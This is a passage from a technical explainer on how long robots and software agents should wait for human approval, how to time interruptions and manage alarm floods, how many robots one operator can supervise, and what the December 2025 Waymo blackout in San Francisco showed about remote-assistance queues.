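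The reward included the value of the meeting and of the user's presence, minus penalties for keeping people waiting, changing the schedule and disturbing the user. The penalty for disturbing the user was higher for a message to a phone than for one on the workstation. The model also ruled out a fourth delay of the same meeting. Because an MDP accounts for later steps, Friday now chose one long delay over many short ones. It also switched strategies when the user moved.

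The table shows the expected utilities that Scerri and colleagues calculated for four simple strategies. The user is an active participant in the small meeting and a passive participant in the large one.

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask and wait without limit | Ask, then act | Ask, buy time, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
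| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses in the third column come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their size means little. The other columns show that asking helps a lot if the user is in the office, but adds nothing for a large meeting when the user is away. The MDP's policy mostly matched these calculations on what to do after asking. But in four of the six situations compared, it delayed the meeting twice before asking, which the simpler model did not predict.

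### What the deployment showed

Ten people in the research group used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes by itself. Friday also chose the presenter in five of seven auctions for a presentation slot, and people decided the other two. The new version never repeated the four serious mistakes, and its remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early.

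This is good evidence that the MDP was safer than the rules it replaced, but weaker evidence that its timing was right, because Scerri and colleagues had no objective measure of the best decision and the users belonged to the group that built the system. Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case their assistant decided they were late and delayed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective, draws lessons about privacy and social norms as well as adjustable autonomy.

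The auctions were the clearest case for a simple rule. Conditions hardly varied from one auction to the next, so the researchers replaced the MDP with three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then decided. They replayed the logs of three auctions and found that the two versions' closing times would have differed by only hours, in auctions that ran for days. If urgency and response time are nearly constant at a robot's site, engineers can calculate one deadline and keep it.

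Evidence from robots is more limited. Goodrich and colleagues tested four ways of controlling remotely operated robots and found that the performance of robots with more autonomy dropped less when the operator neglected them. Scerri and colleagues' model produced curves of a similar shape, but they made this comparison after the experiment and did not try to match the actual values.

### Where the numbers come from

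A site can estimate m from its log of requests and answers, but it needs to include the requests that timed out. Suppose the true mean is 10 minutes and the robots stop waiting after 5. Then 39% of requests get an answer, and those answers take 2.3 minutes on average. An engineer who put 2.3 into the formula would set a deadline of almost 22 minutes. The correct estimate is the total time robots spent waiting, including on requests that timed out, divided by the number of answers. For 100 requests, that is about 393 minutes divided by 39, or 10 minutes.

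Q(robot) must be estimated from the robot's record in similar situations, and it falls when the camera gets dirty. Q(operator) is less certain than it looks, because an operator with a long queue may answer carelessly as well as late. Scerri and colleagues assumed that any answer from the user was correct. If the value of the answer falls from 100 to 80 while m rises from 5 to 10, the deadline shrinks from 10 minutes to 2.5.

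Estimating the harm from a delay is mostly a matter of judgement, and the harm may not increase smoothly. If gas will reach a furnace after 12 minutes and the robot needs 3 minutes to close a valve, somebody has to decide by minute 9, whatever the formula gives.

The next table shows how much a wrong value worsens the result in the leak example. Unless a row lists a different value, m is 5, the robot's choice is worth 60 and c is 0.8.

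| Engineers' assumption | True value | Deadline they set | Best deadline | Expected points, set / best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | m = 10 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 64.1 / 68.5 |
| Robot's choice worth 90 | 60 | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 73.9 / 82.7 |
| c = 0.8 | c = 1.6 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 70.8 / 74.7 |

The losses are moderate, and the largest comes from overrating the robot. Scerri and colleagues likewise found that small changes to the weights they used barely affected Friday's behaviour, though with other weights a small change could alter it a great deal. They also found that Friday asked most often when waiting did moderate harm. It asked less often when waiting did little harm, because its own mistakes then did little harm too, and when waiting did great harm, because it couldn't risk a slow reply.

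The formula also treats each decision separately. If 20 robots send requests at the start of a leak, each request makes the others wait longer. If they all have the same ten-minute deadline, every robot still waiting would start to act alone at the same moment. Scerri and colleagues left these interactions to future work.

### Later planners and learned allocation

Later planners for semi-autonomous systems include in every state whether the human or the machine is in control. They treat a transfer of control as an action that may fail, and they can avoid states in which whichever one is in control cannot continue. A robot with such a planner would ask for help with the stairs well before it reached them, because the operator might not take over in time.

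Software can also learn when to move work between people and robots. In *Adaptive Task Allocation in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams under Team Heterogeneity*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2024) use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out decisions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Their system, ATA-HRL, first assigns tasks according to the people's skills and the robots' abilities. At every later step, one part of the system decides whether to reassign anything and, if so, a second part works out the new assignment. The reward includes penalties for frequent and drastic changes, which keep the system from constantly moving tasks.

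ATA-HRL also supplements noisy fatigue measurements with facts that are easier to observe, such as hours worked, and estimates the current state of team members whose reports arrive late. These estimates matter for deadlines too, because a robot that relies on an old report may predict a quick answer from an operator who has since become busy.

Yuan and colleagues tested ATA-HRL in simulated pollution monitoring, where robots photograph sites alone or with an operator's guidance. According to *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, it outperformed teams whose autonomy was fixed. But that result doesn't show how long a robot should wait for an answer. The reward has no separate penalty for delay, so urgency counts only if it affects the performance score.

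If an action is easy to reverse, the robot may not need to wait at all. Scerri and colleagues suggested that an agent could act first and let the user undo the decision. The planner in *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning*, which directs two robot arms in taking apart electric-car batteries, partly follows this approach. The operator can check the order of removal before the arms start, change the goal while they work, and take control at any time. The early check is still useful because an operator who takes control later can't restore a cable that an arm has already cut.

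### When a timeout must not lead to action

An average does not show the risk of an irreversible action. In the leak example, the robot's choice is worth 60 points on average. It could be worth about 60 every time, or it could be worth 90 in 99 cases out of 100 and cause a loss of 2,910 in the other, when the robot mistakes a collapsed worker for a tarpaulin and pushes them aside. The formula gives the same ten-minute deadline either way.

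A large penalty does not solve this. If the designers rate the robot's choice at −2,000 points and m is 5, the deadline becomes 525 minutes, so the robot will wait almost nine hours and then push the object aside. This happens because the penalty for waiting keeps growing until it exceeds any fixed penalty.

The designers therefore have to prohibit the action. In Electric Elves, users could forbid certain actions or situations, and some banned Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. The planner discarded every plan that might break a ban, then chose the remaining plan with the highest expected utility. It also avoided states in which every available action was forbidden, and actions that might lead to them. Scerri and colleagues prove that the resulting plan will never break a ban if it is possible to obey them all. But the proof relies on the planner's model, so it doesn't protect a person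 lying under the tarpaulin if the model leaves out that possibility.

A robot that is not allowed to act alone needs a safe fallback for when the timeout expires, such as stopping or withdrawing. The formula can still set the deadline if the value of the fallback replaces the value of the robot's choice. If withdrawing is worth 20 points and m is 5, the robot should wait 80 / (0.8 × 5) = 20 minutes before it withdraws. It could ask a second person before then, for instance the shift leader after five minutes. In the mine-clearing demonstration, Kaa's timeout passed unanswered questions to software. This would be acceptable here only if Kaa could choose nothing more drastic than the fallback.

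The designers also have to check that the fallback is safe where the robot will use it. The Waymo cars that blocked an ambulance and fire crews in San Francisco had stopped, which is usually cautious. A robot that stops on an escape stairway during a gas leak would also block people's way, so its fallback should be to drive to the next landing and wait there.

Sometimes waiting for an answer causes irreversible harm. If gas is about to reach a furnace, a robot that withdraws lets the gas burn, but closing the wrong valve could cause an explosion elsewhere. For a similar reason, military rules make an exception for some time-critical defences. Before any leak, the site's engineers should decide which valves a robot may close without an answer and test that the robot can recognise them.

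## When a robot should interrupt its operator

Whether a robot needs permission to act is a separate decision from whether and when it should notify someone. A robot that closes a valve without waiting for an answer still has to tell somebody, and a robot that needs approval to move a pallet may be able to wait hours before asking.

Designers have to choose each message's content, recipient, timing and signal, which could be a line in a log, an icon on a map or an alarm tone. KAoS rules can also set the signal. For example, *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a rule that highlights certain items on the operator's display. Before writing such a rule, designers need a way to decide which messages justify an interruption.

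### Weighing delay against interruption

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013, first published in 1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out a method for email. The cost of an interruption depends on what the person is doing, and the cost of a delay depends on the message. Software is usually unsure about both, so it works with averages:

cost of interrupting = Σ P(person's state) × cost in that state

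cost of delay = minutes of delay × Σ P(type of message) × loss per minute for that type

The software should alert the person if a delay would do more harm than the interruption. In the original version, people who aren't alerted eventually check their email anyway. At the inspection site, the software could also deliver the message later, at a better moment, so it should weigh the harm of waiting against how much less disruptive the later interruption would be.

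Suppose the penalty for interrupting an operator is 6 points while they are steering a robot down the stairs and 1 point when they are free, 8 minutes later. Waiting reduces the penalty by 5 points. A robot should hold a report of a blocked aisle that loses 0.5 points of value a minute, because the report would lose only 4 points in that time. It should interrupt with a report of rising gas levels that loses 2 points a minute, because the report would lose 16 points. Interrupting and waiting are equally good when a report loses 0.625 points a minute.

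If the software is only 70% sure that the operator is busy, interrupting now has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 points. Holding the blocked-aisle report for 8 minutes has a penalty of 4 + 1 = 5 points, so the robot should interrupt for this report too.

The robot's uncertainty about what it is reporting matters just as much. An unidentified object might be a hose, with a loss of 0.1 points a minute, or a collapsed worker, with a loss of 40 points a minute. If the chance of a worker is 5%, the average loss is about 2.1 points a minute, so the robot should interrupt even though the object is very likely a hose.

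Horvitz and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails to estimate urgency from clues such as the sender, the number of recipients and phrases like "as soon as possible". One of the researchers then rated 200 messages by hand, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the software's. That is a good result for sorting an inbox, but a few urgent messages could still be ranked near the bottom. The researchers don't report whether people worked better with the alerts.

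The calculation also needs a forecast of when the operator will be free. *Coordinates* (2013) describes a system that estimates how disruptive it would be to interrupt someone now or later, based on the chance that they will be in a meeting and how interruptible that meeting is. An inspection site could use the typical length of each job instead.

A robot can hold a message too long if its forecast of the remaining wait never improves. If busy periods last 8 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, the expected remaining wait is always 8 minutes, however long the message has already waited. The blocked-aisle report would then stay on hold for as long as the operator was busy, which would be more than 24 minutes in about one case in 20.

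### Four ways to time an interruption

In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) tested four ways of timing interruptions. His 36 participants played a video game in which 59 people jumped from a building over four and a half minutes, and the player moved stretcher-bearers to catch them. Meanwhile, 80 small matching puzzles arrived. An open puzzle covered the game, but the game kept running.

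| Method | How a message reaches the person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | It takes over the screen at once | Fastest handling of puzzles, but more mistakes and the most switching between tasks |
| Negotiated | A brief flash announces it, and the person decides when to open it | Best performance in the game, but people put off the puzzles |
| Mediated | Software holds it until the person seems less busy | Middling |
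| Scheduled | It arrives at a fixed time, here every 25 seconds | Least switching, but the worst performance in the game |

People who could postpone the puzzles did not use the extra time to solve them more carefully. According to McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, an earlier account of the experiment, they were procrastinating. He recommends negotiation unless small differences in promptness are critical, and immediate interruption when they are. This fits well with the cost calculation. The inspection site could let messages above the break-even rate take over the screen and announce the others with an icon.

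The case against mediation is weaker, because McFarlane's software judged how busy people were only by counting the jumpers on the screen, and it gave no sign that puzzles were waiting. Mediation may work better with better estimates of how busy people are. *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* reports that timing interruptions based on context significantly shortened the time people needed to resume their main task. But McFarlane points out that someone who delegates interruptions to software must supervise that software.

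Seventeen participants ranked negotiation first, but nine ranked it third or last, so operators could choose their own method for routine messages. They shouldn't be able to choose it for a gas alarm, because the experiment treated both tasks as equally important, which operators at a real site can't do.

### Robots that judge whether a person is free

A robot in the same room can look at the person before it interrupts. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, built a robot that used its own camera to observe the person's posture, gaze and nearby objects such as a phone or book. It approached after 2.5 seconds of consistent signs that the person was free.

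In the experiment, 42 people assembled wooden structures and took breaks while the robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own structures. The robot approached a third of them after a random wait and used its model to time its approach to another third. For the rest, a hidden person watched the camera feed and chose when the robot should approach.

| | Random | Robot's model | Human judge |
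|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before approaching, if the person was busy when the robot came in | 17 s | 46 s | 176 s |
| Average wait before approaching, if the person was idle | 19 s | 10 s | 3 s |
| Share of interruptions in the middle of a task | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Median time from request to help, if the person was busy when the robot came in | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |

The model did better than random timing but far worse than a human judge. Help came faster with the model, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Participants rated the robot as more considerate when it used the model than when its timing was random, and as most considerate when a human controlled it.

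Participants completed about the same number of tasks regardless of how the robot timed its interruptions, partly because they could ignore it when they had too much to do. Banerjee and colleagues note that people seem to cope well with interruptions to manual work, whereas earlier studies found substantial losses from badly timed interruptions to work on a screen. The result may therefore not hold for an operator in a control room.

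There is also no obviously correct moment to interrupt. Two people took turns as the human judge with identical instructions. One never interrupted in the middle of a task, while about 9% of the other's interruptions came mid-task. They could wait for a good moment only because nothing in the experiment was urgent. If delay loses 2 points a minute, a wait of 176 seconds loses almost 6 points, more than the 5 points that good timing saves in the leak example.

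### Alarm floods

Judging each message separately is not enough when dozens arrive together. Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. The Institution of Chemical Engineers gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can manage even ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple.

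In July 1994, lightning caused a disturbance at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. For hours, alarms arrived every two or three seconds. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes how operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overflowed and led to an explosion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, from the British safety regulator HSE, lists several failures, including too many alarms, poor maintenance and screens that gave no overview of the process.

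Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares industry figures with guidance from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment:

| | Guidance | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average per ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Peak per ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

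These figures are old, and EEMUA (2024) has since published a fourth edition of its guidance. The target is demanding but achievable, since about a third of the 37 operator consoles in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) met the average rate during normal operation.

If the inspection site applied the daily figure to its 20 robots, each could raise about seven alarms a day. During a leak, each might report a gas reading and a change of route within the same ten minutes. That would be 40 messages, four times the rate that counts as a flood, and most would have the same cause.

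### Reducing the number of messages

The simplest way to reduce interruptions is to stop sending useless alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* requires every alarm to have a defined response and to leave enough time for it. A robot's report that it has passed an object safely usually needs no response, so the robot should only log it. A few sources often cause most of the alarms. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week.

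Bundling combines several messages into one interruption. Horvitz and colleagues add up the losses from delay that a bundle avoids and subtract the disruption caused by a single, more complex interruption. Suppose three reports each lose 0.3 points of value a minute. If they are sent separately, each should wait, because it loses 2.4 points over 8 minutes but causes 5 points less disruption. Together, the three reports lose 7.2 points. If the bundle causes 7 points of disruption now and 1.5 later, waiting reduces disruption by only 5.5 points, so the software should send it now. During a leak, the software could send the operator one message with a map of all the gas readings and the time of the first reading.

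Suppression withholds messages that are irrelevant under present conditions. The techniques in Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* include suppressing alarms from out-of-service equipment, hiding a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm for the same quantity is on, and shelving, which lets an operator temporarily set an alarm aside. Software could start suppressing routine messages when ten messages arrive within ten minutes and stop when fewer than five do. The gap between these thresholds keeps suppression from switching rapidly on and off, as SAHRTA's two thresholds do for automation.

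### Escalation and acknowledgement

If the operator doesn't respond to an urgent message, the software should escalate it. It can start with a stronger signal to the same person. Horvitz and colleagues' system, for example, could forward important email to a phone or pager depending on how long the user had been away from the office. If the operator still doesn't respond, the software should send the message to someone else.

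When to escalate depends on the last moment at which an answer is useful. If somebody has to decide by minute 9, as in the example of gas nearing a furnace, and the shift leader needs up to 4 minutes to respond, the message has to reach the shift leader by minute 5. Sending it to both the operator and the shift leader at the start would be faster, but each might assume the other was dealing with it. The software can reduce this risk by showing who has taken the job.

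Acknowledging a message does not show that the operator is dealing with the problem. Yokogawa's *Too Much Information* quotes the official report on Milford Haven, which found that operators were at times "doing nothing but acknowledging alarms". Robot software should therefore distinguish between "I have seen this" and "I am dealing with this", and should treat neither as approval for an action. An acknowledgement can silence the alert tone, but the message should stay open until the problem is over, and the tone should return if nobody has acted by a set time.

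### When filtering hides a warning

Filtering can also remove the first sign of a failure. Suppose three robots in neighbouring aisles measure slightly raised gas levels, and the software rates the loss from delaying each report at 0.2 points a minute. The total for an 8-minute delay to all three is only 4.8 points, so the software holds them, even though the three readings together probably mean a leak. The total is far too low here because the pattern matters more than any single reading, although Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values of related messages can overstate their worth.

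Companies face the same problem when they cut their alarms. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may require a tenfold cut in alarms, which companies struggle to make while keeping operators aware of the plant's state.

A log of withheld messages helps if the operator can see how many are waiting and open them at any time. The software should reassess the whole log whenever a new message arrives, so that it can show the first two gas readings when the third comes in. The log also needs a size limit. McFarlane's mediated version let more puzzles accumulate when people were busier, but interrupted them once more than six were waiting. A time limit would ensure that the operator eventually sees a single report that the software has wrongly rated as unimportant.

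Some messages should never wait. If the chance that an unidentified object is a collapsed worker is 1% instead of 5%, the average loss falls to about 0.5 points a minute, and by the formula the report should wait 8 minutes, which few sites would accept. A site could exempt possible injuries, dangerous gas levels and failed safety sensors from all filtering. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, EEMUA's guidance calls for safety-related alarms to be independent of the process control system and generally of other alarms too. Robots would therefore need a separate channel that still works when the message filter has crashed.

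Each class of message needs a careful definition. If a message counts as a possible injury only when the vision software recognises a person, a message about a worker mislabelled as a tarpaulin will end up in the log. A safer definition would cover any new object on the floor that is large enough to be a person. This would also include every fallen tarpaulin, and operators will soon learn to ignore an alarm that sounds ten times a shift, so the site should count how often it sounds before relying on it.

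## How many robots one operator can answer

Each hour, a rule that makes robots ask for approval takes up operator time equal to the number of robots, times the requests each one sends per hour, times the minutes an answer takes. Suppose the inspection site adds a rule that robots need approval to open doors between buildings. Even if each robot reaches such a door only about once in three hours, the rule can double the wait for every answer, including those unrelated to doors, if the operator is already busy most of the time.

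### Fan-out and the correction for waiting

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can handle. Its formula, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich (2003), uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with the robot.

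fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

If each robot at the site works for 24 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can handle, is (24 + 1) / 1 = 25. More capable robots raise this number by working longer between interventions, and better screens raise it by shortening each intervention, as Porat and colleagues' display for drone operators did.

The formula assumes that no robot ever needs attention while the operator is dealing with another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time that robots spend waiting (WT):

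fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator needs a moment to work out what it was doing, because other robots are ahead of it, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If these waits add up to two minutes at the inspection site, the fan-out falls from 25 to 24 / 3 + 1 = 9. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of uncrewed aircraft, including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. The drop was still 36% with highly automated aircraft that needed a person only for exceptions. The correction is awkward to use in planning because the waiting time depends on the number of robots, so engineers have to measure or simulate it for each fleet size.

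### Measured limits

Estimates of how many robots one operator can handle range from fewer than two to twelve. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't, so one robot took up about 43% or 60% of a participant's time, respectively. Olsen and Wood had people assign goals to simulated search robots. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, though Olsen and Wood suspected that this point depends heavily on the task. Other work cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* puts the limit at eight to twelve.

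*FleetScape* (2026), which tests a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used fan-out to choose its fleet sizes. In pilot studies, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control took 38 seconds, including five to grasp the situation. If every interaction took that long, one person could handle about seven drones. It tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

A trial with one robot can also give a rough forecast of an operator's workload with a fleet. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a robot needed while it learned to handle objects such as a test tube or a brush, and calculated that ten such robots would occupy a shared operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. The paper cautions that these averages don't give a maximum for how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits.

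Swarms have by far the most robots per operator. OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, aimed at swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots in cities. Julie Adams and her colleagues studied its field exercises in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* One commander directed more than 100 robots. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for minutes at a time, and the missions succeeded. However, the commander gave tactics to groups of robots and did not approve each robot's actions. Commanding a group saves the operator time because one command covers many robots, but that saving is lost if the operator must approve each robot separately.

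A site can look for its own limit by adding robots until the operator's workload rises sharply. Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, measured the workload of five aerospace students who each used several drones to look for wildfires in a mission that grew harder over 30 minutes. Combined EEG and eye-tracking measurements correlated at about 0.73 with an index of the tasks the students were handling. Such measurements are useful for spotting the rise, but a study of five students can't establish a limit for other operators.

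### The queue at the inspection site

Fan-out gives the number of robots at which the operator has no free time left. Waiting becomes a problem well before that. Suppose the operator can answer 60 requests an hour. The average response time, including the wait in the queue, is then:

response time = 1 / (60 − requests per hour)

If twenty robots each send 2.4 requests an hour, the total is 48 and the response time is 1/12 of an hour, or 5 minutes. If the new rule about doors raises this to 2.7 requests per robot, the total is 54 and the response time is 10 minutes. At 60 requests an hour, the queue keeps growing on average.

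Requests can pile up even when the operator has just been idle, because the operator can't save free time for later. If no requests arrive for five minutes and then seven arrive together, six still have to wait. The busier the operator is, the less free time there is to clear such a cluster before the next one arrives.

The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that answer times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, and that the operator takes requests from a single queue in order of arrival. It also assumes that new requests arrive at the same rate however many robots are waiting. This is wrong with only 20 robots, because a robot standing still encounters nothing new to ask about. The last two columns of the table allow for this by counting requests per hour of work, excluding time spent waiting.

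| Requests per robot per hour | Total per hour | Response time by the formula | Response time if waiting robots send nothing | Robots waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 48 | 5 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 2.0 |
| 2.7 | 54 | 10 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | 60 | no limit | 3.8 minutes | 3.2 |

The site's real response times probably lie between the two columns, because some robots can carry on with other work while they wait. The response times in the more optimistic column don't show how many robots are standing still. If steam or smoke makes every robot ask for help 12 times per hour of work, the queue still can't exceed 20 requests. The response time settles at about 15 minutes, but only because an average of 15 of the 20 robots are standing still.

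### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis when dark traffic signals led them to send a surge of confirmation requests to the company's remote agents. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, Waymo (2026) explained that a car which has asked for confirmation waits until an agent answers. The city's transport agency gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

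| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers start to call its emergency hotline. |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers take longer. |
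| 5:28 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. Dispatchers call again to ask when someone will come for the car. |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about the cars. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, and over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic, so it isn't a count of unanswered confirmation requests.

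Waymo reported no notable problems at dark signals before 5 pm. Its hotline was probably in difficulty by then, because dispatchers made 31 calls between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was a second queue filled by the same blackout, and it affected people who could not work around it. Dispatchers had also had trouble on 8 June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response while the city's emergency centre was active.

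In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie says he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets immediately. SFMTA counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. In seven, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late. SFMTA expects that staff recorded too few incidents because they had more urgent work, but it says it can't always separate the cars' effects from the blackout's.

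### Explanations and remedies

Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered three possible explanations that he labelled speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could answer. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports a loss of mobile data service as the cause, but Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection. The filing's account fits Smith's third explanation best, although having too few staff could have caused the same delays even with a good system.

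Smith also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking each other. A waiting robot at the inspection site sends fewer requests, but a waiting taxi can block the one behind it, which may then need help too, so slow answers can lead to more requests. Answering requests in order of arrival may not clear the jam if the taxi at the front asked last.

Critics disagree about whether more human help is the answer. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, co-author of the correction to the fan-out formula, calls for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor who spoke to CBS News, argues instead that the cars could have pulled over without any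 connection and that less human interference would make them safer. Both sides could accept a better safe fallback, because a late answer does far less harm if the car reliably leaves the traffic lane before it waits, however many staff there are.

Waymo added an alert that warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that it can respond sooner than it did when it suspended service 55 minutes after the surge. It also added the regional outage notice, which in effect answers one question for every car in the region, much as OFFSET's commander gave one order to a group. The notice works only for causes that somebody has anticipated, and a flood or an earthquake could produce questions for which Waymo has no such notice.

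The California DMV, which licenses the cars, has since tightened some rules. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV can now reduce a company's fleet rather than only suspend or revoke its permit. Companies must also report immobilised cars and whether several stopped at the same time.

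A car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96% of the stops in the blackout would not qualify, so a backlog that delays hundreds of cars for several minutes each could barely show up in reports of immobilised cars. The CPUC collects data on stops of two minutes or longer, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports and released the December total voluntarily.

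The CPUC has not made staffing a condition of growth. Its staff asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders during major disruptions, and approved the company's expansion in August, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (CPUC, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff replied that the DMV is responsible for road safety. In September, Commissioner Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed new CPUC rules on exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but it has no section on outages or remote assistance.

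### Why an average staffing ratio fails

A company with enough staff for every ordinary day can easily have far too few for a blackout. In an invented example, 3,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The cars send 1,500 requests an hour, which keep 12.5 agents busy on average. If the requests are independent, their number varies little in such a large fleet, and more than 25 agents would almost never be busy at once, so a team of 70 would seem much larger than necessary.

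If 800 of the cars drive into a blackout and each sends a request every four minutes, the agents receive 12,000 requests an hour from those cars, enough to occupy 100 agents. The team of 70 would fall behind even if it ignored every other car.

When cars need help for unrelated reasons, requests from a large fleet even out, because while one car needs help, many others don't. A common cause removes this effect, since every car in the area needs help at once. The peak then grows in proportion to the number of cars, and its size can't be predicted from a staffing ratio based on a year of ordinary days. The backlog also outlasts the surge, because operators who are normally busy 80% of the time each have only 12 spare minutes an hour. An extra hour of work per operator therefore takes five hours to clear.

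Companies could pay for enough staff to cover the peak, but most of those staff would have nothing to do for most of the year. Keeping trained people on call would be cheaper, provided they can start within minutes. A company can also reduce demand by changing the rule that produces the requests or by taking cars off the road early, but to do either it has to notice the common cause before the queue is long. A simple test is whether many requests of the same type come from the same place. Software can check this much faster than an agent who sees one request at a time.

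### What companies have disclosed about remote staff

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published in February, reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. A few weeks later, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its staffing ratio. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that about half the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in the United States, where a special team handles collisions and contact with the police.

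Forty-three cars per agent is well above the fan-out in most experiments, but the comparison is misleading because the agents answer specific questions from the cars instead of watching or driving them. The cars can also reject the advice. To judge whether the agents are idle or overloaded, one would also need to know how often the cars send questions and how long an answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that seven companies refused to tell a US senator how often their operators intervene.

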